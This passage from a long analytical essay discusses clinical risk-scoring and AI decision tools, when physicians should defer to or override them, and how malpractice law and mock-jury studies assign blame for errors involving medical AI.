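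The company published a description of its overdose model in September 2023. It had trained the model on more than 5,000 people who died of accidental overdoses and 500,000 who did not, and reported a precision of 0.75, meaning that 75% of the people the model flagged had died of an accidental overdose. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the model from this description in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, using Californian prescription records and a national database of insurance claims. Their versions had precisions between 0.01 and 0.32.

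The company's figure could still be correct, because Wang and colleagues predicted different outcomes, such as starting medication for opioid addiction, and the company may use information it has not disclosed. But the precision of 0.75 could be misleading in practice. Bamboo Health's data contained about one death for every 100 other patients. If the precision was calculated on that mixture, and deaths are ten times rarer among the patients physicians see, the same model would have a precision of about 0.23 for those patients.

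### What prescribers do with a score

Patients' accounts show that clinicians sometimes cite a score when they refuse treatment, but not how often scores cause refusals. The nurse practitioner in Indiana might have refused Amirault anyway and used the score as a convenient explanation. McElfresh and colleagues found in 2023 that nobody had evaluated NarxCare's effect on prescribers or patients, and no such evaluation seems to have appeared since.

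Interviews and observations in clinics give some idea of how physicians respond to the scores. *Vigilant Algorithms and the Contagion of Risk in Automated Opioid Risk Assessment* (2026) found that some refuse to use them and others anticipate them or fit them into their own practice, but none can escape them entirely. Physicians' reputations and careers become tied to their patients' scores. A physician may therefore rely on a score she thinks is wrong, prescribing less because she worries about how her prescribing will look to the authorities.

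Duan, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Opioid and Naloxone Prescribing Following Insertion of Prompts*, studied 6,515 clinicians at Kaiser Permanente in California after it introduced electronic prompts to help them comply with state law. Opioid prescribing fell and orders for naloxone, which reverses overdoses, rose. The prompts were not risk scores, and the study had no randomised comparison group, so it is only indirect evidence about NarxCare.

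The best evidence of benefit comes from STORM, a tool the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses to predict overdoses and suicide-related events. In 2018, the department began requiring a team of clinicians to review the care of patients with the highest predicted risks, roughly the top 1%. *Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids* (Strombotne, Legler and colleagues, 2023), a randomised trial, found that identifying these patients and requiring a review was associated with fewer deaths from any cause. The trial tested the score and the review together, so it does not show that giving prescribers the score alone would reduce deaths.

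A trial now in progress tests a risk score with and without further pressure on the prescriber. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes a plan to randomly assign primary care practices to usual care, a passive flag for patients at elevated risk of overdose, or the flag plus alerts that prompt clinicians to make an active choice and justify it. The main outcome combines three measures of safer prescribing after four months. It does not include pain, so the trial could show that prescribing became safer but not whether patients still had enough pain relief.

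## When a physician ought to defer

Some physicians refuse opioids because of a risk score, and others override warnings that turn out to be correct. To say that either has made a mistake, one needs a view of when a physician ought to follow a tool. The argument for deference has three premises:

1. The tool is more accurate than the physician on cases like this one.
2. The physician cannot reliably tell when the tool is wrong.
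3. The tool aims at what the decision should aim at.

If all of these are true, she should follow the tool even when its advice looks wrong to her.

In *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, Funer and Wiesing (2024) argue that a physician's authority to decide does not entitle her to ignore a tool that would serve her patient better. A patient may refuse treatment for a bad reason or for none, but a physician has freedom of judgement only because it helps her serve the patient. She may still depart from the tool's advice, and sometimes must, when she has arguments that it is not best for this patient. This seems right, and it means that whether she ought to defer depends on whether the tool would in fact serve the patient better.

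### Formulas against clinicians

The evidence on accuracy predates computers. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which Illinois prisoners would violate parole. As Recht (2025) recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Burgess scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as whether he had held a job, and added up the points. He compared the results with the judgements of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men.

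| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |

The score also gave an answer for every man, whereas the psychiatrists classed some as uncertain.

The psychologist Paul Meehl discussed this study and about a dozen others in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He used "clinical prediction" to mean a specialist's informal judgement, and "statistical prediction" to mean the use of a fixed rule based on how often outcomes had occurred in the past. He found that the rules were seldom worse than clinicians who had the same information, and often better.

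Later meta-analyses had similar results. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. According to Recht, the formula was ahead by at least five percentage points in 46% of the paper's 136 comparisons, the clinicians were clearly ahead in fewer than 6%, and the rest were close. In a second meta-analysis, from 2006, statistical methods did better in 52% of 48 comparisons and clinicians did better in 10%.

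A well-tested formula is therefore unlikely to be worse than a physician's judgement, but in about half of these comparisons it was not much better. Meehl also limited his claim to questions with a few possible answers, and thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended ones. His claim does not cover a language model that proposes a whole treatment plan, so the model's accuracy needs separate evidence, such as the trials in which models working alone scored as well as physicians or better.

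### Averages and individual patients

Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition once researchers score predictions by their average success. Take all the patients whose recorded data are identical, and let *q* be the share who will have the outcome. Let *S*(*p*, 1) be the score for making prediction *p* about a patient who has the outcome, and *S*(*p*, 0) the score for making it about one who doesn't. Then:

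average score = *q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0)

The best prediction depends only on *q* and the scoring rule. Suppose 70 of 100 such patients will recover, and each correct prediction earns one point. A formula that predicts recovery for all of them scores 70. A physician who has only the recorded data and predicts recovery for 70 and death for 30 will, on average, be right about 49 of the first group and 9 of the second, for a score of 58. To beat 70, she needs information that is not in the data.

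Recht calls this a rigged game, because the choice to score by averages largely decides who wins. Some clinicians have objected to averages altogether. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so, since his future depends on the pattern of his own life. The medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill gave what seems the right reply in 1952, that if every patient is unique, past patients give the clinician no basis for treatment either. A physician who relies on her experience is also generalising from earlier cases, usually far fewer of them.

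The calculation assumes that the tool has the right rate for patients like this one. Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay unchanged for decades, although they lose their value within years as patients and treatments change. A tool may also do worse in unusual cases, as the sepsis model seemed to when patients had conflicting signs. If nobody has tested a tool on patients like this one, its overall accuracy is a weak reason to defer. But the physician may have seen few such patients herself, so an unusual case is not automatically a reason to prefer her judgement.

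### Broken legs

Meehl gave a famous example of a fact that should override a formula. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict that he stays at home.

Physicians often have relevant information that an algorithm lacks. Suppose a sepsis tool issues a warning mainly because a patient's lactate is high, but the physician saw him have a seizure shortly before the blood test. Seizures also raise lactate, so if the tool has no record of the seizure, she has a good reason to discount the warning. A physician's skills can matter too. Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Many roads lead to Rome*, interviewed 24 physicians at a Belgian hospital, one of whom said that both he and his patient benefit from "the road that I know best". If one operation has fewer complications on average but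 the surgeon has performed the alternative hundreds of times with excellent results, the alternative may well be safer in his hands.

The usual reply, made by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), is that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and so replace more right answers than wrong ones. Nearly every patient is unusual in some way, and a physician who dislikes a recommendation can usually find a feature that seems to justify rejecting it. A broken leg is a better reason than most because anyone can check it and it almost settles the outcome, neither of which is true of a feeling that the patient looks better than his numbers.

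The tool may also have used the fact already, in which case she counts it twice. Radiologists tended to do this when they combined an AI's output with their own reading. She therefore needs to know at least which data the tool uses.

Meehl asked clinicians who insist that a case is special, "Why should we care whether you think this one is different?" He thought the only rational way to answer was to count how often they are right when they say a case is different.

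### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 80 of 100 patients, and the physician overrides it for 30. Because there are only two possible answers, each override either corrects an error or introduces one.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physician accepts | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| Physician overrides | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

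She corrects 12 errors and spoils 18 right answers, so accuracy falls from 80 to 80 + 12 − 18 = 74.

This physician has some skill at spotting errors. The tool was wrong in 40% of the cases she overrode, compared with 11% of those she accepted. If she had overridden 30 cases at random, she would on average have corrected 6 wrong answers and reversed 24 correct ones, leaving accuracy at 62%. But on a yes-or-no question, her overrides raise accuracy only if the tool is wrong in more than half of them.

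This condition becomes harder to meet as tools improve. If a tool is right with probability *a*, whatever prompts an override must be more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times as common among the tool's errors as among its right answers. That threshold is 4 for a tool that is right 80% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. A broken leg easily meets the stricter standard, but a vague unease probably doesn't. The physician in the example overrode 60% of the errors and 22.5% of the right answers, a ratio of only 2.7. If she had overridden only the ten cases where her evidence was strongest, and had been right in seven of them, accuracy would have risen to 84%.

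When there are more than two possible answers, a physician who overrides the tool can replace one wrong answer with another. Her overrides then help if she is right more often than the tool in the cases she overrides, even if both are right less than half the time.

Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Suppose that in all 30 overrides the tool's answer was "no sepsis" and the physician gave antibiotics anyway. She treated 12 patients who had sepsis and 18 who did not. Accuracy fell by six points, but the overrides were worthwhile if the benefit to each patient with sepsis was more than 1.5 times the harm to each of the others. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) similarly concludes that differences between rules and clinicians probably arose because the two used different thresholds for a positive diagnosis, and that the better method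 for a given condition depends on the benefits and harms.

Physicians recognise some of a tool's errors much more readily than others. Intensivists would have stopped most of the extreme doses in the Imperial College simulation, while inexperienced radiologists accepted most of the false mammogram suggestions. A hospital could follow Meehl's advice and record overrides and their outcomes, but one physician's record would take a long time to become informative. If she is right in 12 of 30 overrides, her true rate could plausibly be from about 25% to nearly 60%. Grouping overrides from many physicians by the reason they gave would be more useful. If those who cited a recent seizure were right in 45 of 50 cases, the developers could add seizures to the tool's data.

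### Accurate about the wrong thing

A tool can accurately predict an outcome other than the one the patient cares about most. Suppose 80 of every 100 patients survive for a year with an operation and 70 without it, but 50 can live independently with the operation and 60 without it. A tool designed to maximise survival will recommend the operation. A patient who most wants to keep living at home should probably decline it, and a more accurate survival forecast would not change this.

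A physician can accept a system's forecast and still reject its recommendation. According to *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026), the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch think that a physician ought, as a matter of knowledge, to align her verdict with a superior system's, but that doing so would violate the principles of patient-centred medicine. Deferring only on the likely outcomes removes some of this difficulty, because she can still choose among the treatments with the patient.

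Often, however, a single recommendation combines the forecast with the weighing of outcomes. Pozzi and colleagues describe a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in a minor artery of the lung, a history of intestinal bleeding and chronic kidney disease. A hypothetical tool recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the physician prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. The first option guards against the clot and the second against bleeding, and guidelines leave the choice open. The patient is afraid of bleeding because of earlier experience with these drugs. A record of good recommendations for similar patients cannot show how much weight this patient would give to each danger, so the physician has to ask. This also limits the physician's discretion, because her own fear of bleeding is no better a guide to the patient's priorities than the tool's default.

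### Disagreeing with a colleague and with a tool

When two physicians reach different diagnoses, each should take the disagreement into account. Philosophers call people epistemic peers if they are equally competent and have the same evidence. According to the equal weight view, people should give a peer's opinion as much weight as their own, and so become less confident when they disagree.

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, accept this view for physicians but argue that a tool cannot be a peer. Physicians base diagnoses on reasons, and can settle a dispute by exchanging them until one persuades the other or both see that they need another test. A tool's output comes from correlations in its data, and the physician's arguments cannot change it. She needs a justification to dismiss the output but cannot question the reasoning behind it, so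 the burden of proof falls on her. Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues, in *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine*, agree that a tool cannot replace the exchange of arguments between physicians, even when explanation methods make its output easier to interpret. A physician interviewed by Van Cauwenberge and colleagues complained that with a tool, unlike a colleague, "it ends with a suggestion".

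Part of this account is out of date, because a physician can now ask a language model for its reasons, object to them and receive a revised answer. But the stated reasons may not be what produced the answer. Lopez and colleagues also found that models often repeated a clinician's mistakes after receiving her reasoning. A model's revised answer is therefore probably weaker evidence than a colleague's change of mind.

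Kempt and Nagel also set aside track records, because a good record does not explain why a particular diagnosis is correct. This seems too hasty, since a record can still show which of two conflicting diagnoses is more likely to be correct. Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 90% of patients and a physician for 80%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 of every 100 patients, and the tool will be right in 18 of those cases, or 69%. The physician can learn this without any explanation of the tool's answers. If both were right 80% of the time, each would be right in half of their disagreements, which is the special case that the equal weight view describes.

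Exchanging reasons with a colleague can reveal that his advice didn't account for a decisive fact. He might say, for example, that he had not heard about the patient's seizure. This is a large advantage, but a tool's output can still have value when no such conversation is possible.

Kempt and Nagel test their view with a thought experiment. A physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague gives a conflicting diagnosis but dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say the physician may not adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer bear responsibility for it. But she could surely adopt it and take responsibility for it herself, whatever the legal rules on liability. Physicians regularly act on written reports from specialists they have never spoken to.

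### Whether opacity defeats deference

Many tools are opaque, meaning that nobody can follow in useful detail how they turn a patient's data into an output. *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare* (2020), by Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, describes a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify a skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. Without knowing how the algorithm reached its result, she cannot easily tell how much weight to give it. Pozzi and colleagues report that Grote and Berens nonetheless thought deferring could seem reasonable, because the algorithm had probably learned from the opinions of several experts. That is a reason to expect it to do better than one dermatologist, but it will also have learned any mistakes those experts share.

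Alex John London defends the use of opaque tools more generally in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He points out that physicians prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain. If medicine accepts a drug because it works, he argues, it should judge software by its tested accuracy too. The comparison works well for tools that have improved patients' outcomes in trials, but less well for those that have only matched past records, since a drug with equivalent evidence would not be ready for routine use.

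In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly argue that a physician can be justified in believing an algorithm's output, even if she cannot trace how it was produced, when there are good indicators that the process is reliable, such as thorough testing and a history of success. They add that this justification does not settle what to do about the result, because treatment also involves weighing risks and values.

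Opacity alone is therefore not enough reason to reject a tool's advice. Explanations have so far seldom helped physicians reject wrong advice. Opacity does become a problem when the physician knows a relevant fact but cannot tell whether the tool has already used it. A list of the tool's inputs, with the values it received for the patient, would solve much of that problem without explaining the whole calculation.

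### A second physician

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement". If a tool's diagnosis contradicts the physician's, she must get a second opinion from another physician. If the tool confirms her diagnosis, she doesn't need to do anything more. The rule is partly modeled on breast cancer screening in Germany, where a second expert automatically checks the first one's reading. Under the rule, the tool would do the routine checking and a human would settle the conflicts.

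Whether having a second physician settle disagreements with the tool improves decisions depends on how independent her judgment is. Suppose the tool is right for 80 of 100 patients and the first physician for 70, with unrelated errors. They agree on 62 patients and are right for 56 of them, or 90%. They disagree on the other 38, and the tool is right for 24 of those. If the second physician is also right 70% of the time, with errors unrelated to either, she will settle about 27 of the 38 correctly. That brings the total to about 83, compared with 80 for the tool alone.

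But physicians share training and can be misled by the same signs. Suppose the second physician is right in only 12 of the 24 disagreements where the first was wrong, and in 12 of the 14 where the first was right. She then settles 24 of the 38 disagreements correctly, which brings the total of correct answers to 80, the same as if everyone had followed the tool. The rule would still do much better than the first physician working alone, but the 38 extra consultations would produce no more correct answers than deferring to the tool. A second physician is more likely to help if she examines the case before learning what the others concluded.

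The rule also treats agreement as safe. Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, object that the burden of proof should be the same for agreement and disagreement, since a physician and a tool can agree and both be wrong. In the example this happens for 6 patients, but it could happen for 14 if the physician's and the tool's errors overlapped more, and nobody would review those cases. The objection is sound, though a second opinion on every agreement would cost too much. Disagreement is still the better trigger for most reviews, and a hospital could have another physician check a random sample of the agreements.

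A physician might also consult the tool first and then fit her own diagnosis to its output, so that no disagreement appears. Kempt and Nagel (2021) acknowledge this in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* and suggest software that responds only after she has entered a diagnosis. This would preserve the tool's output as a check on her diagnosis, but she would lose any benefit from seeing good advice first.

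The rule is harder to apply to treatment. Pozzi and colleagues point out that a patient with a clot in the lung may need treatment before a second physician can review the case, and that the second physician might disagree with both the first and the tool. They think no single protocol suits every disagreement, and recommend finding out whether the disagreement is about the evidence, how much weight it deserves or the patient's values. The physician could then repeat a test, refer the patient to a specialist or change the plan. In their example, the physician settles on a short course of blood thinners.

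This is sensible when she has time to investigate, but a compromise between two proposals is not necessarily safer than either. A short course might prevent less clotting than the full course and still cause the bleeding she wanted to avoid. Kempt and Nagel's rule also requires another physician to ask. They accept that where no doctor is available, the need for care can outweigh the risk of a wrong diagnosis, and that laypeople could then use a suitable diagnostic tool by themselves.

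## Blame and legal liability

When a patient is harmed, a court may have to decide whether the physician should have followed the tool's advice. It judges her by the standard of care, roughly what a competent physician would have done in the same circumstances, so a bad outcome does not by itself make her negligent.

According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), a patient in the United States or Germany must generally prove that the physician owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury. Disputes about AI advice are mostly about whether the physician breached that duty. American juries decide this question after hearing experts hired by each side, whereas German courts appoint an independent medical expert whose opinion often settles it.

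Courts traditionally judged physicians by custom, meaning what other physicians normally do. Courts in some American jurisdictions now ask what a reasonable physician would do, so a jury can find a common practice careless. When physicians disagree about a decision, there is no single custom to follow. English courts have long asked whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support the physician's choice, so two physicians who would give the same septic patient different doses can both meet the standard.

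### Four outcomes

The advice can be right or wrong, and the physician can follow or refuse it. These combinations carry very different legal risks.

| | Physician follows the advice | Physician refuses the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice is right | The patient usually does well, so a claim is unlikely | The patient may be harmed, and the tool's output becomes evidence against the physician |
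| Advice is wrong | The patient may be harmed, and the court asks whether a competent physician would have noticed the error | The patient usually avoids harm, so nobody sues |

A physician who often overrides a tool therefore gets no legal credit for the tool's errors that she catches. If she rejects 100 warnings and is right about 98, a jury will hear only about one of the two she got wrong, and it will already know that the tool was right.

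In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen pointed out that, because the law favours standard care, a physician who accepts an unusual recommendation risks liability if the patient is harmed, even if such recommendations save lives on average. Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that for now "the safest way to use AI is as a confirmatory tool". This is sensible legal advice, but AI cannot improve physicians' decisions if they use it only to confirm what they have already decided.

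### Jurors and unusual chemotherapy doses

Price, Gerke and Cohen described the law, but jurors might judge differently. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), an experiment run in March 2020 with a sample designed to represent American adults. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version.

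Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision. Higher ratings implied less liability. Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment with American adults, German adults and German physicians. The physicians stood in for the experts that German courts appoint.

| Participants | Standard advice accepted | Standard advice rejected | Nonstandard advice accepted | Nonstandard advice rejected |
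| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians, 2023–2024 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' third figure as 60.07, an evident slip on a seven-point scale.)

Jurors took the AI's agreement as a stronger defence than conformity with ordinary practice. A physician who accepted standard advice and one who rejected nonstandard advice both gave 900 mg, and both patients were harmed, but in 2020 the first physician was rated 1.22 points higher. Among physicians who gave 4,500 mg, the one whom the AI had advised to do so was also rated 1.22 points higher. Giving the standard dose raised a physician's rating by only 0.68 points, whether or not the physician had followed the AI.

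They were also fairly tolerant of physicians who followed bad advice. When a physician accepted a recommendation for five times the usual dose and the patient was harmed, the average rating was still above 5. A physician who refused that recommendation and gave standard care scored 4.55. Refusing unusual advice did not protect her, contrary to what the 2019 analysis would have predicted.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the American findings have held up over time. The pattern has held, but the AI's agreement added only 0.42 points to American jurors' ratings in 2023, about a third of what it added in 2020. The drop may come from changes in public opinion or from differences between the two surveys. In the 2023 survey, Americans rated accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice about equally.

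German physicians were more lenient than the public and rated accepting either kind of advice almost identically. The researchers think people in every group give credit both for following the AI and for giving standard care. This is less certain for the physicians, because there were only 248 of them and the predicted interaction was not statistically significant. Their ratings also fit the simpler explanation that they preferred acceptance.

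Participants rated reasonableness and did not reach verdicts. They also judged only cases in which harm had already occurred, whereas a physician's legal risk depends on how likely harm is. If she is confident that the recommended dose would injure the patient, refusing it may be the best way to avoid a lawsuit as well as the right thing to do. Alexander Stremitzer, one of the researchers, makes this point in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*.

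### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied missed diagnoses in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Some participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, which led to irreversible brain damage. Others read about one who missed a lung cancer, and the patient died. The versions differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had flagged the abnormality. According to AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, 1,334 American adults took part.

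*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports how often the mock jurors sided with the patient when the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. The comparison figures come from AZmed and 2 Minute Medicine (2025).

| | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
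| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The two accounts disagree about which of the first two lung cancer figures is which, but these are less than two points apart.

Radiologists had much more to lose from the AI's disagreement than to gain from its agreement. When the AI flagged the bleed that the radiologist had missed, the share of jurors who sided with the patient was 16.6 percentage points higher than when there was no AI. When the AI also missed the bleed, the share was only 6.3 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

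Using AI can lower a radiologist's overall risk of losing a lawsuit, even though it makes each bleed she misses harder to defend in court. Suppose she would miss ten bleeds a year without the tool, and its warnings lead her to find six of them. If she rejected its warnings about the other four and every patient with a missed bleed sued, she would lose about three cases at the rate in the table, compared with between five and six without AI. The tool would increase her overall risk only if she rejected most of its correct warnings.

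Jurors can reasonably give the AI's output some weight. If the software detected the bleed, the bleed was probably visible, and a careful radiologist might have found it. But such software also flags many scans that show no bleed, and jurors may not know this.

Jurors sided with the patient less often when the researchers told them the AI's error rates. When the AI had flagged the bleed, disclosing that half of its flags were false reduced the share who sided with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%, lower than when the radiologist had used no AI. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, the researchers told some jurors its false omission rate, the share of scans it marks as clear that contain an abnormality. Among those jurors, the share fell to 34.0% for the bleed and 56.4% for the cancer.

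Jurors may have become too lenient about the rejected warning. If half of a tool's flags are correct, a flagged patient has an even chance of a brain bleed, which is a strong reason to look again carefully. A competent radiologist will reject many flags at that error rate, but this does not mean that this radiologist had a good reason to reject this one.

### Reading the scan twice

In a later experiment, Bernstein's team tested whether a more careful procedure would protect the radiologist. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case. Physicians suspected a stroke and needed to check for bleeding before giving a clot-dissolving drug. The AI flagged a bleed, the radiologist saw none, and the drug made the bleeding worse.

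Penn State reports that 282 participants each read one of two versions of a case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. She reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Nearly 75% of the first group found that she had failed in her duty of care, compared with 53% of the second.

The second reading did not change the patient's outcome, so jurors must have credited the radiologist for the procedure itself. This fits the legal standard, which is whether the physician took reasonable care. Consulting another physician when the tool disagrees, as Kempt and Nagel propose, might provide similar protection. But the experiment varied both the number of readings and whether the first was independent of the AI, so it cannot show which of these influenced the jurors. It also does not show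 that reading twice finds more bleeds, and Bettelheim questions whether radiologists would have time to do so.

### From mock juries to real courts

Participants in all these experiments read a short description alone, whereas a real jury hears witnesses for days and then has to agree on a verdict. Each side would call an expert, and the radiologist's lawyer would presumably bring up the AI's error rate if it were favourable. The large differences between versions are good evidence that AI output can influence lay people, but 72.9% is not an estimate of how often radiologists would lose in court. Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, although each side's guess about what a jury would do affects the settlement.

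There are few real cases to compare with. Michelle Mello and a co-author looked for guidance in more than 800 injury and negligence cases, but some involved conventional software or arose outside health care (Stanford Health Policy, *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*). Bettelheim's *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026) mentions an Alabama wrongful death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

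The mock cases also had a clear right answer, because the bleed and the cancer were present. A jury considering a sepsis dose would have no such fact to rely on, and experts might disagree about what the physician should have done. If physicians withdraw life support because of a mistaken forecast, the family may see no error to sue over. Malpractice law therefore provides little protection against mistaken forecasts of death.

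### Blame without control

The Alabama agreement illustrates a common objection to calling the physician the final decision-maker:

1. People should be blamed for a mistake only to the extent that they could have prevented it.
2. Physicians often cannot tell when a tool is wrong.
3. Calling the physician the final decision-maker does not make her any better at telling.
4. So it gives her more of the blame without giving her more control.

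Johns Hopkins researchers argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that people see the human operator as controlling the technology, and so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" (quoted in Bettelheim). They noted that people consistently considered physicians more liable than the companies that sell AI, the health systems that adopt it or the regulators.

The second premise has good support. Even physicians with 20 hours of training scored much lower when a language model's advice contained planted errors, and most of the radiologists in the mammography experiment accepted most of the false suggestions. The AMA gives the example of a plausible recommendation, based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, that the physician may be unable to check. A hospital may also require her to use the tool, or she may not know that a triage system has misjudged how ill a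 patient is.

Physicians can catch some errors without knowing how the software works. In the Imperial College simulation, physicians would have stopped 83% of the dangerous doses. A physician who lets a tenfold overdose run cannot use the software's opacity as an excuse, because she only needed to look at the dose.

The usual reply to the objection is that someone must answer to the patient. The patient agreed to be treated by a physician, often knows nothing about the software, and cannot be expected to work out which of several companies caused the injury. Many physicians accept this. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one psychiatrist imagined a colleague leaving the decision to a machine and the patient then dying by suicide, and said, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know." The organisation representing America's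 state medical boards has published principles that place responsibility on the physician. Law360 reports that this emphasis surprised Glenn Cohen, who thought some liability should fall on developers and on hospitals that buy or introduce AI badly.

The reply shows that the patient needs someone to turn to, but not that this person should pay for every error. A physician can explain what happened and apologise while the hospital compensates the patient and recovers the money from the developer. The physician would still be liable for errors she could have prevented, such as ignoring an allergy the patient had told her about. The hospital would be liable if it never tested the tool on its own patients, and the developer if it knew about a fault and said nothing.

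A more radical answer is to make the company the provider. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, that would let states license companies to diagnose and treat patients with AI, in some cases without human supervision. The company would then have the same kind of relationship with the patient as a physician has, which would settle who must answer to the patient. An obvious weakness of the bill is that the company receives a provisional two-year licence on its own sworn statement if the state does not decide within 90 days. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026.

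### The AMA's proposal

In October 2026 the AMA published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). The framework also targets indemnification clauses, in which a customer agrees to cover the vendor's losses if someone sues.

In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal legislation to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Under its policy, organisations that require physicians to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

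The proposal is strongest on compulsory tools. A hospital that requires its physicians to use a product has chosen it, can test it, and sees its results across thousands of patients, so it is much better placed than any single physician to discover that the product fails for people with kidney disease, for example. Disclosure would also help, since physicians cannot allow for an error rate they don't know. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring the software, while the trade group for device makers opposes monitoring rules that ignore a product's actual risk.

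The protection for physicians is harder to assess because it depends largely on what "as intended" means. If the term includes checking the advice against the patient's condition, a careless physician would remain liable and a careful one would gain some security. If it only means following the software's instructions, the protection could cover a physician who accepted an obviously dangerous dose.

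The proposal could also make it legally safer to accept advice than to override it. A law that covers injuries caused by an AI product would help a physician who followed wrong advice, but it might not help one who wrongly rejected advice after careful thought, because the AI did not cause that injury. Mock jurors already tend to favour physicians who follow the advice. Legislators could avoid adding to the pressure to accept it by also protecting physicians who record a sensible reason for an override.

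In June 2026 the AMA adopted policies intended to keep AI under physician oversight, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). Claiming the final say is in some tension with asking not to be liable for the result. The two are compatible if physicians remain liable for errors they could reasonably have caught, but broader protection from liability would be hard to reconcile with the claim that their judgement is indispensable.

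### Legal duties of oversight

Some laws already require physicians to supervise the tools they use. Since September 2025, practitioners in Texas who use AI to help with diagnosis and treatment must review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. A US federal rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from clinical algorithms. In *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*, the AMA objects that the rule creates new duties and possible penalties for physicians who rely on such tools.

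The European Union's AI Act puts more of the burden on the system's design. Developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, must build them so that people can understand the systems' limits, disregard their output and stop them. The Act also mentions automation bias by name. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In late 2026 these duties did not yet apply to medical devices.

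Such requirements address the objection about control better than a bare duty to review, but they cannot guarantee that oversight works. A physician with a stop button, the authority to press it and a day's training may still not recognise when a patient's case requires her to use it.

Physicians' duties may also grow as tools improve. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, a review, reports an emerging argument that once some AI tools are highly accurate or in standard use, a physician could be negligent for failing to consult them. Where the standard of care is based on custom, this would require no new law once physicians normally used the tool.

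### Whom physicians hold responsible

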